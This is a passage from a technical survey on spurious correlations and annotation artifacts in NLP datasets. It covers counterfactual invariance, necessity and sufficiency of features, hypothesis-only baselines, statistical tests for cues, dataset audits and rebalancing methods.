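Even the right form of independence does not guarantee invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an example with two fair coins, Z and U, in which the outcome is 1 if exactly one of them shows heads. Z and the outcome are statistically independent, yet turning over Z always changes the outcome. An outcome unaffected by Z could produce the same frequencies. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence conditions put no bound on how often a change in Z changes a yes-or-no prediction.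 Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their evidence that the matching penalty still helps comes from their swapping experiments.

Fawkes and Evans also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant to Z only if it relies solely on variables that Z does not influence. For example, if a film's genre affects every aspect of a review, the only classifier invariant to genre is one that gives every review the same label.

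### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein compares uniform label probabilities with counterfactual invariance in a toy grammar. Each sentence has a subject, a linking verb and a description, as in "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious". By construction, only the verb and the description affect the sentiment. The grammar produces four kinds of sentence with these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
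|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The number α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the food goes with the sentiment. Dividing the probability of a positive pizza sentence by that of any pizza sentence gives

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2.

With α = 0.6 this is 0.8, so "pizza" is a good predictor of positive sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. A feature can therefore be informative and still label-irrelevant.

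Negation gives the reverse case. A positive sentence combines a plain verb with a favourable adjective ("was great") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb with an unfavourable adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence combines a plain verb with an unfavourable adjective ("was disappointing") with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb with a favourable one ("wasn't great"). If both probabilities are 1/2, the four forms are equally common, and each verb and each adjective occurs equally often with both labels. As with the two coins, neither the verb nor the adjective is informative alone, but adding or removing the negation reverses the sentiment of every sentence.

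So neither label-irrelevance nor uniform label probabilities implies the other. Eisenstein adds that uniformity is very unlikely in practice. If β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.8, people negate a little more often in negative sentences than in positive ones. A sentence with a negated verb is then negative with probability 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.67, and one with a favourable adjective is positive with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. Ordinary usage produces these correlations even without annotator bias, which Gardner and colleagues had considered their main source. Full uniformity requires α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = 1/2, and a larger grammar would add further conditions.

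He proposes concentrating on features that are informative even though the label does not depend on them. Their correlations with the label are also the most likely to fail in other data. For example, the popularity of pizza may differ between groups of reviewers, while the meaning of "delicious" is much more stable.

Counting can find the informative features, but it cannot show which of them are label-irrelevant. Someone who knows the task has to judge that, for instance by deciding that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who acts in the film. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without such domain knowledge.

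Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge to train a language model in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. An automated pipeline, following a policy developed with domain experts, labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct answer must contain. They then trained the model to respond consistently only to the pairs where the difference has no such effect.

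Neither account separates "wasn't" from "great". In the toy grammar, both words can be informative and changing either one reverses the label, although many people feel that a classifier should connect sentiment with the adjective and not with the negation.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues separate such features by asking two questions about each: how often removing it changes the label, and how often adding it produces the label. They take the two measures from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity of a feature value xᵢ for a label y is

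PN(xᵢ, y) = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y).

Here Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) is the label the text would have if something else stood in place of xᵢ and the rest stayed the same. The measure starts from texts that have both the feature and the label. For a word, the replacement is a random other word that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is

PS(xᵢ, y) = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y).

This measure is the chance that adding the feature to a text that has neither the feature nor the label produces the label. Both measures are averages over many texts, and individual texts can differ from them. For example, "not" usually has high necessity for contradiction, but the hypothesis "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" contradicts the premise "The woman was happy" with or without "not".

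Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency. Under a strict reading, nearly every feature is spurious, because context can almost always override a feature's effect on the label. In practice, they count a feature as non-spurious if its PS is high. They divide spurious features by their probability of necessity (PN). Features with low PN and low PS, such as a director's name, are irrelevant to the label. Features with high PN and low PS are necessary but insufficient, because the label depends on them only in combination with other parts of the text.

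They place word overlap in the second class. Their example is the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing a word of the hypothesis usually destroys the entailment, as in "The teacher paid the doctor", although "An actor paid the doctor" preserves it. The necessity of overlap is high because most random replacements are not synonyms. But high overlap does not guarantee entailment, as the pairs that McCoy and colleagues built show.

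The word "amazing" is harder to classify under this scheme. Joshi and colleagues' example of a feature with high sufficiency is a whole sentence, "the movie is brilliant", which would probably make a neutral review positive. The single word "amazing" is less sufficient, and its necessity depends on the length of the review, since a long favourable review usually remains favourable without it.

The definition of PS also gives an odd result for negation. In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, negating a positive sentence always makes it negative, so "not" has a PS of 1 for the negative label and a spuriousness of 0. Yet "wasn't disappointing" contains a negation and is positive. PS doesn't capture this because it is computed only over texts that do not already have the label, which excludes negative texts that negation would make positive. Joshi and colleagues call "not" insufficient. This fits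 their verbal explanation, that the word decides the label only in combination with others, better than it fits the formula.

### Experiments with "!!" and word overlap

Joshi and colleagues tested whether classifiers and training methods treat the two kinds of feature differently, since the division would otherwise matter little. They used MNLI and mostly RoBERTa-large. Their irrelevant feature was "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, which they added or deleted so that 25 percent of the examples had it and 90 percent of those were neutral. Their necessary feature was word overlap, which MNLI already contains.

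In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues removed the correlation between feature and label from the data. They grouped examples by whether they contained "!!", and separately by whether more than 80 percent or less than 20 percent of the hypothesis words occurred in the premise. They balanced the labels within each group, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other.

Which group the model had been trained on made little difference for "!!" but a large difference for word overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. Recognising that "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" requires knowing a synonym, while recognising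 that "He lives in the northern part of Canada" entails "He stays in a cold place" requires knowing a fact about the world.

The next experiment removed the feature from the model's representation, the list of numbers the network uses to summarise a text. The method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear classifier to detect the feature from these numbers, deletes the information that classifier used, and repeats. Removing "!!" did not significantly affect NLI accuracy. Word overlap became much harder to detect after about 300 rounds, and at that point accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, though the average over all examples fell less. With negation, accuracy took more rounds to fall, but then fell suddenly. A plausible reason is that the model represents "not" and overlap as parts of larger patterns, so deleting them also deletes information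 the task requires.

The third approach, probing, leaves the representation unchanged and measures extractability, which is how easily a simple classifier can detect the feature from the representation. Joshi and colleagues report extractability as a compression score, where a higher score means the feature is easier to extract. They compared standard training with four methods for reducing reliance on a cue. Subsampling balances the data, product of experts and debiased focal loss give less weight to examples that can be classified from the cue alone, and group DRO minimises the error on the group with the highest error.

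| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

Word overlap and negation remained as easy to extract as before, or became slightly easier. "!!" became much harder to extract with subsampling and group DRO, but hardly changed with the other two methods. The probe still detected it with at least 97.7 percent accuracy in every case. A model does not necessarily misuse a feature just because a probe can extract it, since a model that handles "not good" correctly has to represent "not" somewhere.

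These comparisons are weakened by the fact that "!!" and word overlap differ in more than necessity. The "!!" is an artificial mark added to otherwise ordinary examples, while word overlap is a natural property accompanied by many differences in content. An experiment with number sequences avoids this problem by using the same feature in two tasks. Each sequence has ten symbols, and the feature is the presence of the number 2. In one task, the label is 1 if the first two symbols are identical, so the 2 is irrelevant. In the other, the presence of a 2 reverses this label, so removing it always changes the answer.

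Joshi and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on both tasks while varying how strongly the 2 correlated with the label. When the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to extract as the correlation weakened. It remained easy to extract when it was necessary, even with no correlation, as one would expect if the network needs it to compute the answer. This last case matches Eisenstein's balanced negation.

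### Invariance as a goal

Making a classifier invariant to an irrelevant feature is a sensible goal, but it can reduce accuracy. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. After standard training, inserting the misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 percentage points from its level on unaltered reviews. Their alternative method with a strong penalty reduced the drop to 4.9 points, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9 to 71.6 percent. The 4.9-point drop also somewhat understates the names' remaining effect, because effects in the two classes partly cancelled out.

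For a necessary feature such as "not", a better goal than invariance is for the prediction to change when the label does. Joshi and colleagues are rather pessimistic that balancing or removal will achieve this, because the underlying problem is that the model has not learned rare combinations such as double negation. They suggest adding examples of these combinations or using larger models. They also see promise in prompting large language models, which avoids training on a biased dataset.

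An experiment by Veitch and colleagues is compatible with this, although it penalized BERT for depending on negation words during training on MNLI. The penalty for dependence given the label greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. A model can still use "not" under this penalty. A perfect classifier would satisfy independence given the label, because its predictions are always the same within each label. It would violate overall independence, because hypotheses with negation are more often contradictions, and the penalty for overall dependence gave no improvement over standard training. When the penalty given the label was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair, which also satisfies independence given the label.

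Veitch and colleagues also show that an invariant classifier may have to give up useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review that readers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is strictly invariant to enthusiasm cannot use the extra detail, even if detail is helpful everywhere. Their guarantee that invariance gives the best worst-case performance covers only correlations they call purely spurious, in which the feature does not affect the label in this way.

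### The cost of estimating necessity

Estimating necessity and sufficiency requires producing and labelling texts that nobody wrote. To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly sampled examples, then labelled the results themselves. They obtained 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for "!!". If each estimate is based on 20 texts, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.58 to 0.92 for negation and 0 to 0.16 for "!!". A sample of that size is enough to distinguish the PN of negation from that of "!!", but not from that of word overlap. They do not estimate PS, and argue that knowledge of the task is often enough to judge whether PN or PS is high or low.

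Language models have since made the editing cheaper. Ravuru and Srivastava used GPT-4o to remove a pattern from a text while preserving its label, then used Qwen3-32B to check the result. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the right label. Checking is still the least reliable step. On 1,350 NLI examples chosen because people disagreed about them, Qwen3-32B agreed with the human majority 80.3 percent of the time.

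Ravuru and Srivastava describe word overlap and negation as logically independent of the relation between premise and hypothesis, whereas Joshi and colleagues call both necessary. The disagreement comes from the kind of edit considered. If a random word replaces "not", the label usually changes, so "not" counts as necessary. But if an editor may rephrase, "The shop is not open" can become "The shop is closed" with the same label, so "not" counts as dispensable. A PN value therefore means little without knowing how the replacements were chosen.

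The same dependence affects their tests of sentiment. They found words strongly associated with a label in two review datasets, but removing those words while preserving the sentiment left BERT's predictions almost unchanged. BERT may still use sentiment words, because an edit that keeps a review favourable must leave or add other signs of approval.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of replacement matters. Large language models were asked to rate the risk of a prompt and name the features that most influenced the rating. Replacing the first feature named with a strongly contrasting one changed the rating about 71 percent of the time, while replacing it with another expression of the same kind of risk changed the rating about 31 percent of the time. These figures are based on the model's output rather than the correct label, so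 they required no human labelling and took much less work to obtain than the PN of Joshi and colleagues. They show which features a model relies on, but not whether it should rely on them.

### The five features compared

The table applies each account to the five features. The entries for "amazing" and the director's name are inferred from the definitions, and the PN values are Joshi and colleagues' estimates for NLI.

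| Feature | Uniform label probabilities | Effect of editing on the label | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "!!" added to MNLI | spurious | none | irrelevant (PN 0) |
| Director's name | spurious | almost none | irrelevant |
| "Amazing" | spurious | often changes it | often sufficient, sometimes necessary |
| "Not" | spurious | often changes it | necessary but insufficient (PN 0.8) |
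| Word overlap | outside the word-based version | often changes it, unless the edit uses synonyms | necessary but insufficient (PN 0.7) |

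## What dataset statistics show about cues

Researchers can look for cues in a dataset without examining models trained on it. They can withhold part of the input that the task requires and measure how often a simple classifier still predicts the right label. They can also count how often each word or other feature occurs with each label.

### Classifying hypotheses without their premises

On NLI, a classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than always giving the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* with fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. Trained on SNLI hypotheses alone, it labeled 67.0 percent of examples correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always giving the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent,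 compared with a baseline of about 35 percent.

Researchers call this test a hypothesis-only baseline. Poliak and colleagues ran it on ten NLI datasets in the same year. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), it did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them.

The score is a lower bound on how well labels can be predicted from hypotheses alone, because another classifier may score higher. Srikanth and Rudinger's RoBERTa model reached 70 percent on SNLI hypotheses. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained the smaller ELECTRA-Small and got 61.6 percent, compared with 89.4 percent when the same network received both sentences.

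A hypothesis-only baseline also misses cues that involve both sentences, because it does not see the premise. In SNLI, 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, but only 0.2 percent of the other hypotheses do. Since the three labels are about equally common, such a hypothesis is entailed roughly 96 percent of the time.

### Pointwise mutual information

To find the words behind these scores, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label:

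PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ] = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ].

PMI is 0 if the word makes the label neither more nor less likely, and it rises as the word becomes a better sign of the label. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs with only one of them has the maximum PMI of log 3, or about 1.1. Any word that occurs just once reaches this maximum, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count, which moves the values of rare words towards 0.

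The words with the highest values point to habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. "Nobody" and "no" go with contradiction because denying the premise is an easy way to contradict it. "Sleeping" also goes with contradiction, since a sleeping person is not doing whatever the premise describes. "Animal" and "outdoors" go with entailment because workers replaced specific words such as "dog" with general ones. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a detail or a purpose that the premise does not mention. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since they paired a sample premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailment "There are animals outdoors."

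No single word accounts for much of the 67 percent. Of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI, the most frequent occurs in only 3.2 percent of contradictions. Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), whereas 60 percent of entailments have seven or fewer.

### A model of biased collection

PMI has no set threshold above which a value matters, and only the added counts adjust it for how often a word occurs. Gardner and colleagues instead use a statistical test that they derive from a simple model of how cues get into a dataset.

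The model starts from an ideal distribution that meets the uniformity condition, so a text with the feature xᵢ has the label 1 with probability 1/2. An annotator draws texts from this distribution. Whenever a text has the feature and the label 0, the annotator rejects it with probability r and draws again. For example, someone who collects film reviews might pass over some negative ones that contain "amazing".

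Half of the texts drawn with the feature have the label 1, and the annotator keeps all of them. The other half have the label 0, and the annotator keeps a share 1 − r of these. Drawing again does not change the proportions, so in the finished dataset

p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

Without rejection this is 1/2, and it rises to 1 as r approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues use the model to approximate the result of many kinds of human bias, and do not claim that people actually write or select texts this way.

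The test asks whether the observed share of a label is too far from the unbiased share to be an accident. If a feature occurs n times and a share p̂ of those texts have the label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the unbiased share, 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for three. The table gives z when the observed share equals the one the model predicts.

| r | Share with label 1 | z for 100 occurrences | z for 10,000 occurrences |
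|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.513 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 3.3 | 33.3 |

With r = 0.2, a hundred occurrences are too few to distinguish the bias from chance, but ten thousand are more than enough. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the cue easier to detect, because the share stays at 0.556 while the random variation around it shrinks. Hiring more annotators helps only if their biases differ enough to cancel out, and people who read the same instructions tend to share some biases.

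Testing thousands of words requires a strict threshold, or many words will pass by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI and allowed a 1 percent chance of even one false positive across all of them, which requires a z-statistic of about 5. A word with r = 0.2 in a two-label task passes this threshold after roughly 2,000 occurrences.

### Strong cues and frequent cues in SNLI

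Gardner and colleagues found many more words above the threshold than a PMI analysis would suggest. "For" and "to" have the highest z for neutral, which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose. "There" and "near" are among the highest for entailment. Such words are only slightly more common with one label, but they are so frequent that chance cannot explain the difference.

Two word pairs from Román Jaimes's audit of SNLI show how much the choice of measure matters. In the training data, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, 42 percent of them in contradictions. By the formula above, z is about 60 for "nobody is" and about 33 for "in the", both far above the threshold.

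Román Jaimes, however, regards "in the" as noise. The pair came first in a ranking by local mutual information, an older measure that multiplies PMI by the number of times a pair occurs with the label. Román Jaimes replaced this number with its logarithm, which put "nobody is" first and "is sleeping" second. Each of the top fifteen pairs in the new ranking occurs with the contradiction label at least 83 percent of the time. This ranking is useful for finding a short list of strong cues to repair, while the z-test is better for checking whether words reveal anything about the label. UNMASK, the method of Ravuru and Srivastava, also applies a statistical filter before testing a classifier.

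Weak but frequent cues may also matter to models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words, with no other text, to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher on the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The difference was 2.2 points for a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence. The high-z groups also mix weak cues like "for" with much stronger ones, so the averages do not show how much the weak cues contribute.

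A cue can have a high z because of the rules of a language rather than an accident of collection. In another dataset, the task is to decide whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or to a noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks" (verb) and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" (noun). The combination of "have" and "of" nearly always has the same answer because English grammar allows hardly any other, and Gardner and colleagues do not count it as an artifact.

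### News articles and tribunal decisions

Audits in 2026 found similar problems in very different datasets. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a widely used collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. Published classifiers regularly achieve F1 scores above 0.98 on it. F1 combines the share of fake articles a classifier catches with the share of its "fake" verdicts that are right, and its maximum is 1. The real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

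Each article has a subject field, and no subject occurs in both classes. A classifier given only this field scored 1.000. Given the title and body instead, it scored 0.9935. Verma then removed the agency's name, which appeared in 99.2 percent of real articles and almost no fake ones. Verma also removed duplicate articles, which had caused 19 percent of the test articles to appear in the training data. The score fell only to 0.9814.

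After Verma also deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, the classifier still scored 0.926. The remaining differences were mostly in house style. Reuters typically uses words such as "said" and the names of weekdays, while the other sites use "video" and "featured image". Cleaning the data word by word is therefore very unlikely to remove these cues.

In the terms used earlier, let s be "was published by an outlet flagged by fact-checkers" and t be "is fake". Every article has both features or neither, so the s-only rate is zero and a classifier can fit the labels equally well using either feature.

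Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random fake item a higher "fake" score than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Three classifiers trained on the news collection, including DistilBERT, scored between 0.54 and 0.57. These scores suggest that the classifiers had learned little about truth that carries over to other text, but the kind of text had also changed, since LIAR statements average 18 words and the news articles about 415.

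Cues in legal data arise differently, because judges write their decisions after they have made up their minds. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their classifiers received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, and predicted whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other result. The judge's wording, such as "respondents failed to", can reveal the outcome even in a summary meant to leave it out.

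Watson and colleagues had a language model review the 5,000 three-word phrases their best word-counting classifier used, and it marked 200 as revealing. A classifier that used only these 200 reached a macro-F1 of 56.1, compared with 62.3 for the one that used all 5,000 and about 51 for legal experts who read the same summaries. The list is rough, since on a sample of 30 phrases the language model agreed with one expert about 67 percent of the time and with another 53 percent.

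### Answers without questions

The same approach works for question answering if a classifier receives the answers without the questions. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its original multiple-choice version put one correct answer among four or five incorrect ones. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that many of these answers were paraphrases of each other, which test-takers could exploit by picking the odd one out. The benchmark's creators therefore introduced a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question.

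Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited the 790 answer pairs of the new version. They described each answer by six surface features:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

A linear classifier given only these six values distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 68.9 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. The two answers to each question were both in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier was never tested on one answer after training on the other.

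Negation was the most important cue. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25 percent of correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of incorrect ones. Accuracy fell to 62.5 percent when the negation count was removed. Some of the link between negation and correctness comes from the topic, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often "no". Namjoo and colleagues accept this, but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, an answer's style should not reveal so much about whether it is correct.

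The same six features were also applied to 13 other benchmarks. The worst was HaluEval QA, in which models have to recognise made-up answers. Its AUC was 0.973, mainly because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. HaluBench has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA. At the other end of the range, the AUC was 0.525 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 0.509 for PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

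A dataset can score low in this audit and still contain cues. SNLI scored only 0.591, yet fastText correctly predicted two thirds of its labels from the hypotheses alone. The six features include no content words such as "sleeping" or "outdoors", so they miss most of what fastText could use.

### A dataset built to avoid cues

Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, tried to prevent cues from the start. They had the language model GPT-5.2 write sentence pairs about Southeast Asian culture under set rules. A contradiction could not just add "not", a neutral hypothesis could not contain "might", and the three hypotheses for a premise could differ by at most four words in length. They then removed pairs that a word-counting classifier or a standard NLI model labelled correctly, and had GPT-5.2 write replacements. The final dataset of 2,160 pairs consists of a "normal" set, which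 passed the first round of filtering, and a "hard" set of rewritten pairs.

As a check, Chomphooyod and colleagues asked two versions of the language model Gemma to label the hypotheses without the premises. The models' F1 scores were between 21 and 29 out of 100, below the 33 expected from guessing, compared with 76 to 88 when they were given both sentences. The researchers conclude that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

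This check is much weaker than the one on SNLI, because Gururangan and colleagues trained their classifier on the dataset's hypotheses and labels. A model that was only prompted had no chance to learn which words go with which label in SEA-NLI, so its failure is weak evidence that no such words exist. The models may have scored low because they gave the same answer most of the time. With three equally common labels, always answering "neutral" gives an average F1 of about 17.

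Some cues seem to remain, judging by two rules that Chomphooyod and colleagues tried. The first predicts entailment for the highest word overlap, contradiction for medium overlap and neutral for the lowest. It scored 54.1 on the normal set and 39.7 on the hard set. The second ranks hypotheses by length in the same way and scored 39.0 on the normal set and 54.0 on the hard set. They attribute its hard-set score to an excess of entailments.

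### Whether balancing can remove all cues

Removing the examples that a cue-based classifier gets right is the simplest way to clean a dataset, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that it can create new cues. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will remain only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and will become a sign against contradiction. Removal also discards useful examples, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal.

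Namjoo and colleagues reduce the first risk by removing answer pairs one at a time. At each step, their method removes the pair that most supports the classifier's current rule, then refits the classifier. Once the AUC falls below a chosen threshold, the method puts back any pair that does not raise it again. For TruthfulQA, this left 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. An older method, AFLite, uses a neural network's representation of the examples to remove those that are easiest to classify. It left an AUC of 0.603 with the same number of pairs kept. The comparison favours the new method because it uses the same six features for pruning as for scoring.

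Another approach is to add edited examples. Suppose a share p of the texts with a certain word have the label 1. Someone edits each text, leaves the word in place and changes the correct label with probability s. In the edited texts, the share with label 1 is then

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

If the word was initially biased, this equals 1/2 only when s = 1/2. Gardner and colleagues prove a more general version under strong independence assumptions, so they recommend edits that change the label about half the time. They compared two existing sets of edits. In BoolQ, editing a question changed the answer 43 percent of the time for the median word, and nearly all links between single words and answers disappeared. In IMDB reviews, every edit changed the label, and the links looked much the same as before, probably because editors who reverse a verdict also replace the words that express it.

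Román Jaimes kept each hypothesis fixed and had a language model change the premise so that the label changed. If the dataset includes both the originals and the edits, half the copies of each hypothesis have the old label and half have a new one. This removes much of the information in the hypothesis about the label. Some remains because the edits always turned contradictions into entailments, so "nobody is" now appears equally often with these two labels and never with neutral.

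Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing cannot succeed completely, because it removes either too little or too much. Balancing single words removes too little, as their "very good" example showed, but balancing pairs can already remove too much. Consider a task where the label is 1 if exactly one of two positions holds a 1, so that only the pair of values determines the label. If each pair had to occur equally often with both labels, a model could learn nothing from the two positions. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate degree of balancing could remove every spurious correlation and still keep enough to learn from.

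Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between dataset filtering and larger models. HellaSWAG, a test of common sense, excludes examples that a model found easy. The first models scored 47 percent on it, but a later, larger model reached 93 percent. Scores on several other filtered datasets rose similarly, usually within a year or two. Schwartz and Stanovsky think that larger models find subtler correlations that the filters missed, but the scores alone cannot establish this, because larger models may also be better at the task.

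They argue convincingly that we can't expect to remove every cue, but that is not a reason to keep particular ones. They grant that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations and help models generalise. How practical this is depends on the cue. Balancing six features of short answers was manageable, though it meant losing 40 percent of the pairs, whereas the news collection would need different articles, such as true and false ones from the same publisher.

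### Available cues and the models that use them

A model may not use a cue even if the cue predicts the label. Gururangan and colleagues looked for evidence that models use such cues by dividing the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it mislabelled. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4 percent on the easy examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

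A model that uses cues would be expected to show this gap, but examples with cues may also be easier for a model that compares the two sentences properly. For example, replacing "dog" with "animal" produces both a cue and an easy inference. A score of 72.7 percent on examples where the hypothesis-only classifier always failed is hard to explain unless the model used the premise. The same objection applies to Román Jaimes's proposal to treat any SNLI accuracy between 33.3 and 61.6 percent as probably due to cues, because a model can solve an example by reasoning even when the answer can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

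The tribunal data show that a classifier can depend little on a cue even when the cue is available and predictive. The 200 revealing phrases alone were nearly enough for a classifier. But when Watson and colleagues deleted them from the test texts, the macro-F1 of a classifier trained on the full texts fell only from 62.3 to 60.9. A classifier trained without the phrases scored 61.6. Watson and colleagues infer that it had found genuine legal signals. It may also have found revealing phrases that were not on the list, just as Verma's classifier still recognised house style after losing its 1,000 strongest words.

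Models trained on the same data can also differ in how much they use a cue. Namjoo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on top of nine pre-trained networks, using all the TruthfulQA answers. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new answer pairs with the style reversed, so that the false answer had the negation, the hedging and the extra length. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which shows that it followed the style. Training on the 476 cleaned pairs raised this to 45.0 percent, while training on random subsets of the same size gave an average of 24.2 percent. The classifier built on BGE-Multi-Gemma2 scored 63.4 percent without any cleaning. Both classifiers were originally trained on the same data, so its AUC of 0.715 could not predict which one would follow the cues.

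## Controlled training: how much counter-evidence makes a model drop a cue

The classifiers trained on TruthfulQA relied on answer style to very different degrees, although they all learned from the same answers. To study such differences, researchers can build training sets with different s-only rates, train the same model on each, and measure its s-only error. These experiments can show how many s-only texts a model needs as counter-evidence before it stops relying on a cue, and why some cues require far more than others.

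### Grammars, insertions and subsampling

The experimenter needs texts in which s and t take whatever values the design requires. Lovering and colleagues generate sentences from templates. One template for subject-verb agreement is "The (noun 1) of the (noun 2) (verb) the (noun 3)". A program sets whether noun 2 is singular, which fixes s, and whether the verb agrees with noun 1, which fixes t. It sets the two separately, so it can produce any mixture of the four groups, and its labels are always correct. But sentences such as "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" vary much less than ordinary writing.

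Other researchers insert a marker into natural texts, like the "!!" that Joshi and colleagues added to NLI hypotheses. To get a marker that looks less artificial, Eshuijs and colleagues used a name-recognition program to find the actors in IMDB reviews, then swapped in a chosen actor of the same gender. Insertion gives full control over s and keeps the original text and label, but it works only for features that researchers can add without changing the label, which excludes word overlap and "not".

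Subsampling leaves the texts as they are and controls which ones enter the dataset. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That!*, used it to build SMNLI from three genres of MNLI. They tied each genre to one label: government texts to contradiction, fiction to neutral, and travel writing to entailment. To add an example, they first pick a genre at random. With probability ρ they pick the label tied to that genre, and otherwise they pick one of the other two labels at random. Then they draw an MNLI pair that has this genre and this label. The number ρ is therefore

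ρ = P(Y = y_s | S = s),

where y_s is the label tied to genre s. Lamb and colleagues call it predictivity, a term they take from Hermann and colleagues.

At ρ = 1/3, each of the other two labels also has probability (2/3) × (1/2) = 1/3, so the genre carries no information about the label. Lamb and colleagues used this value for their 7,200 training pairs and for the first of four test sets. ρ is 0.9 in the second test set and 0.1 in the third. In the fourth it is 0.9 again, but each genre is paired with a different label than in the other sets. At ρ = 0.1, a government text is a contradiction less often than chance, so the genre is evidence against that label.

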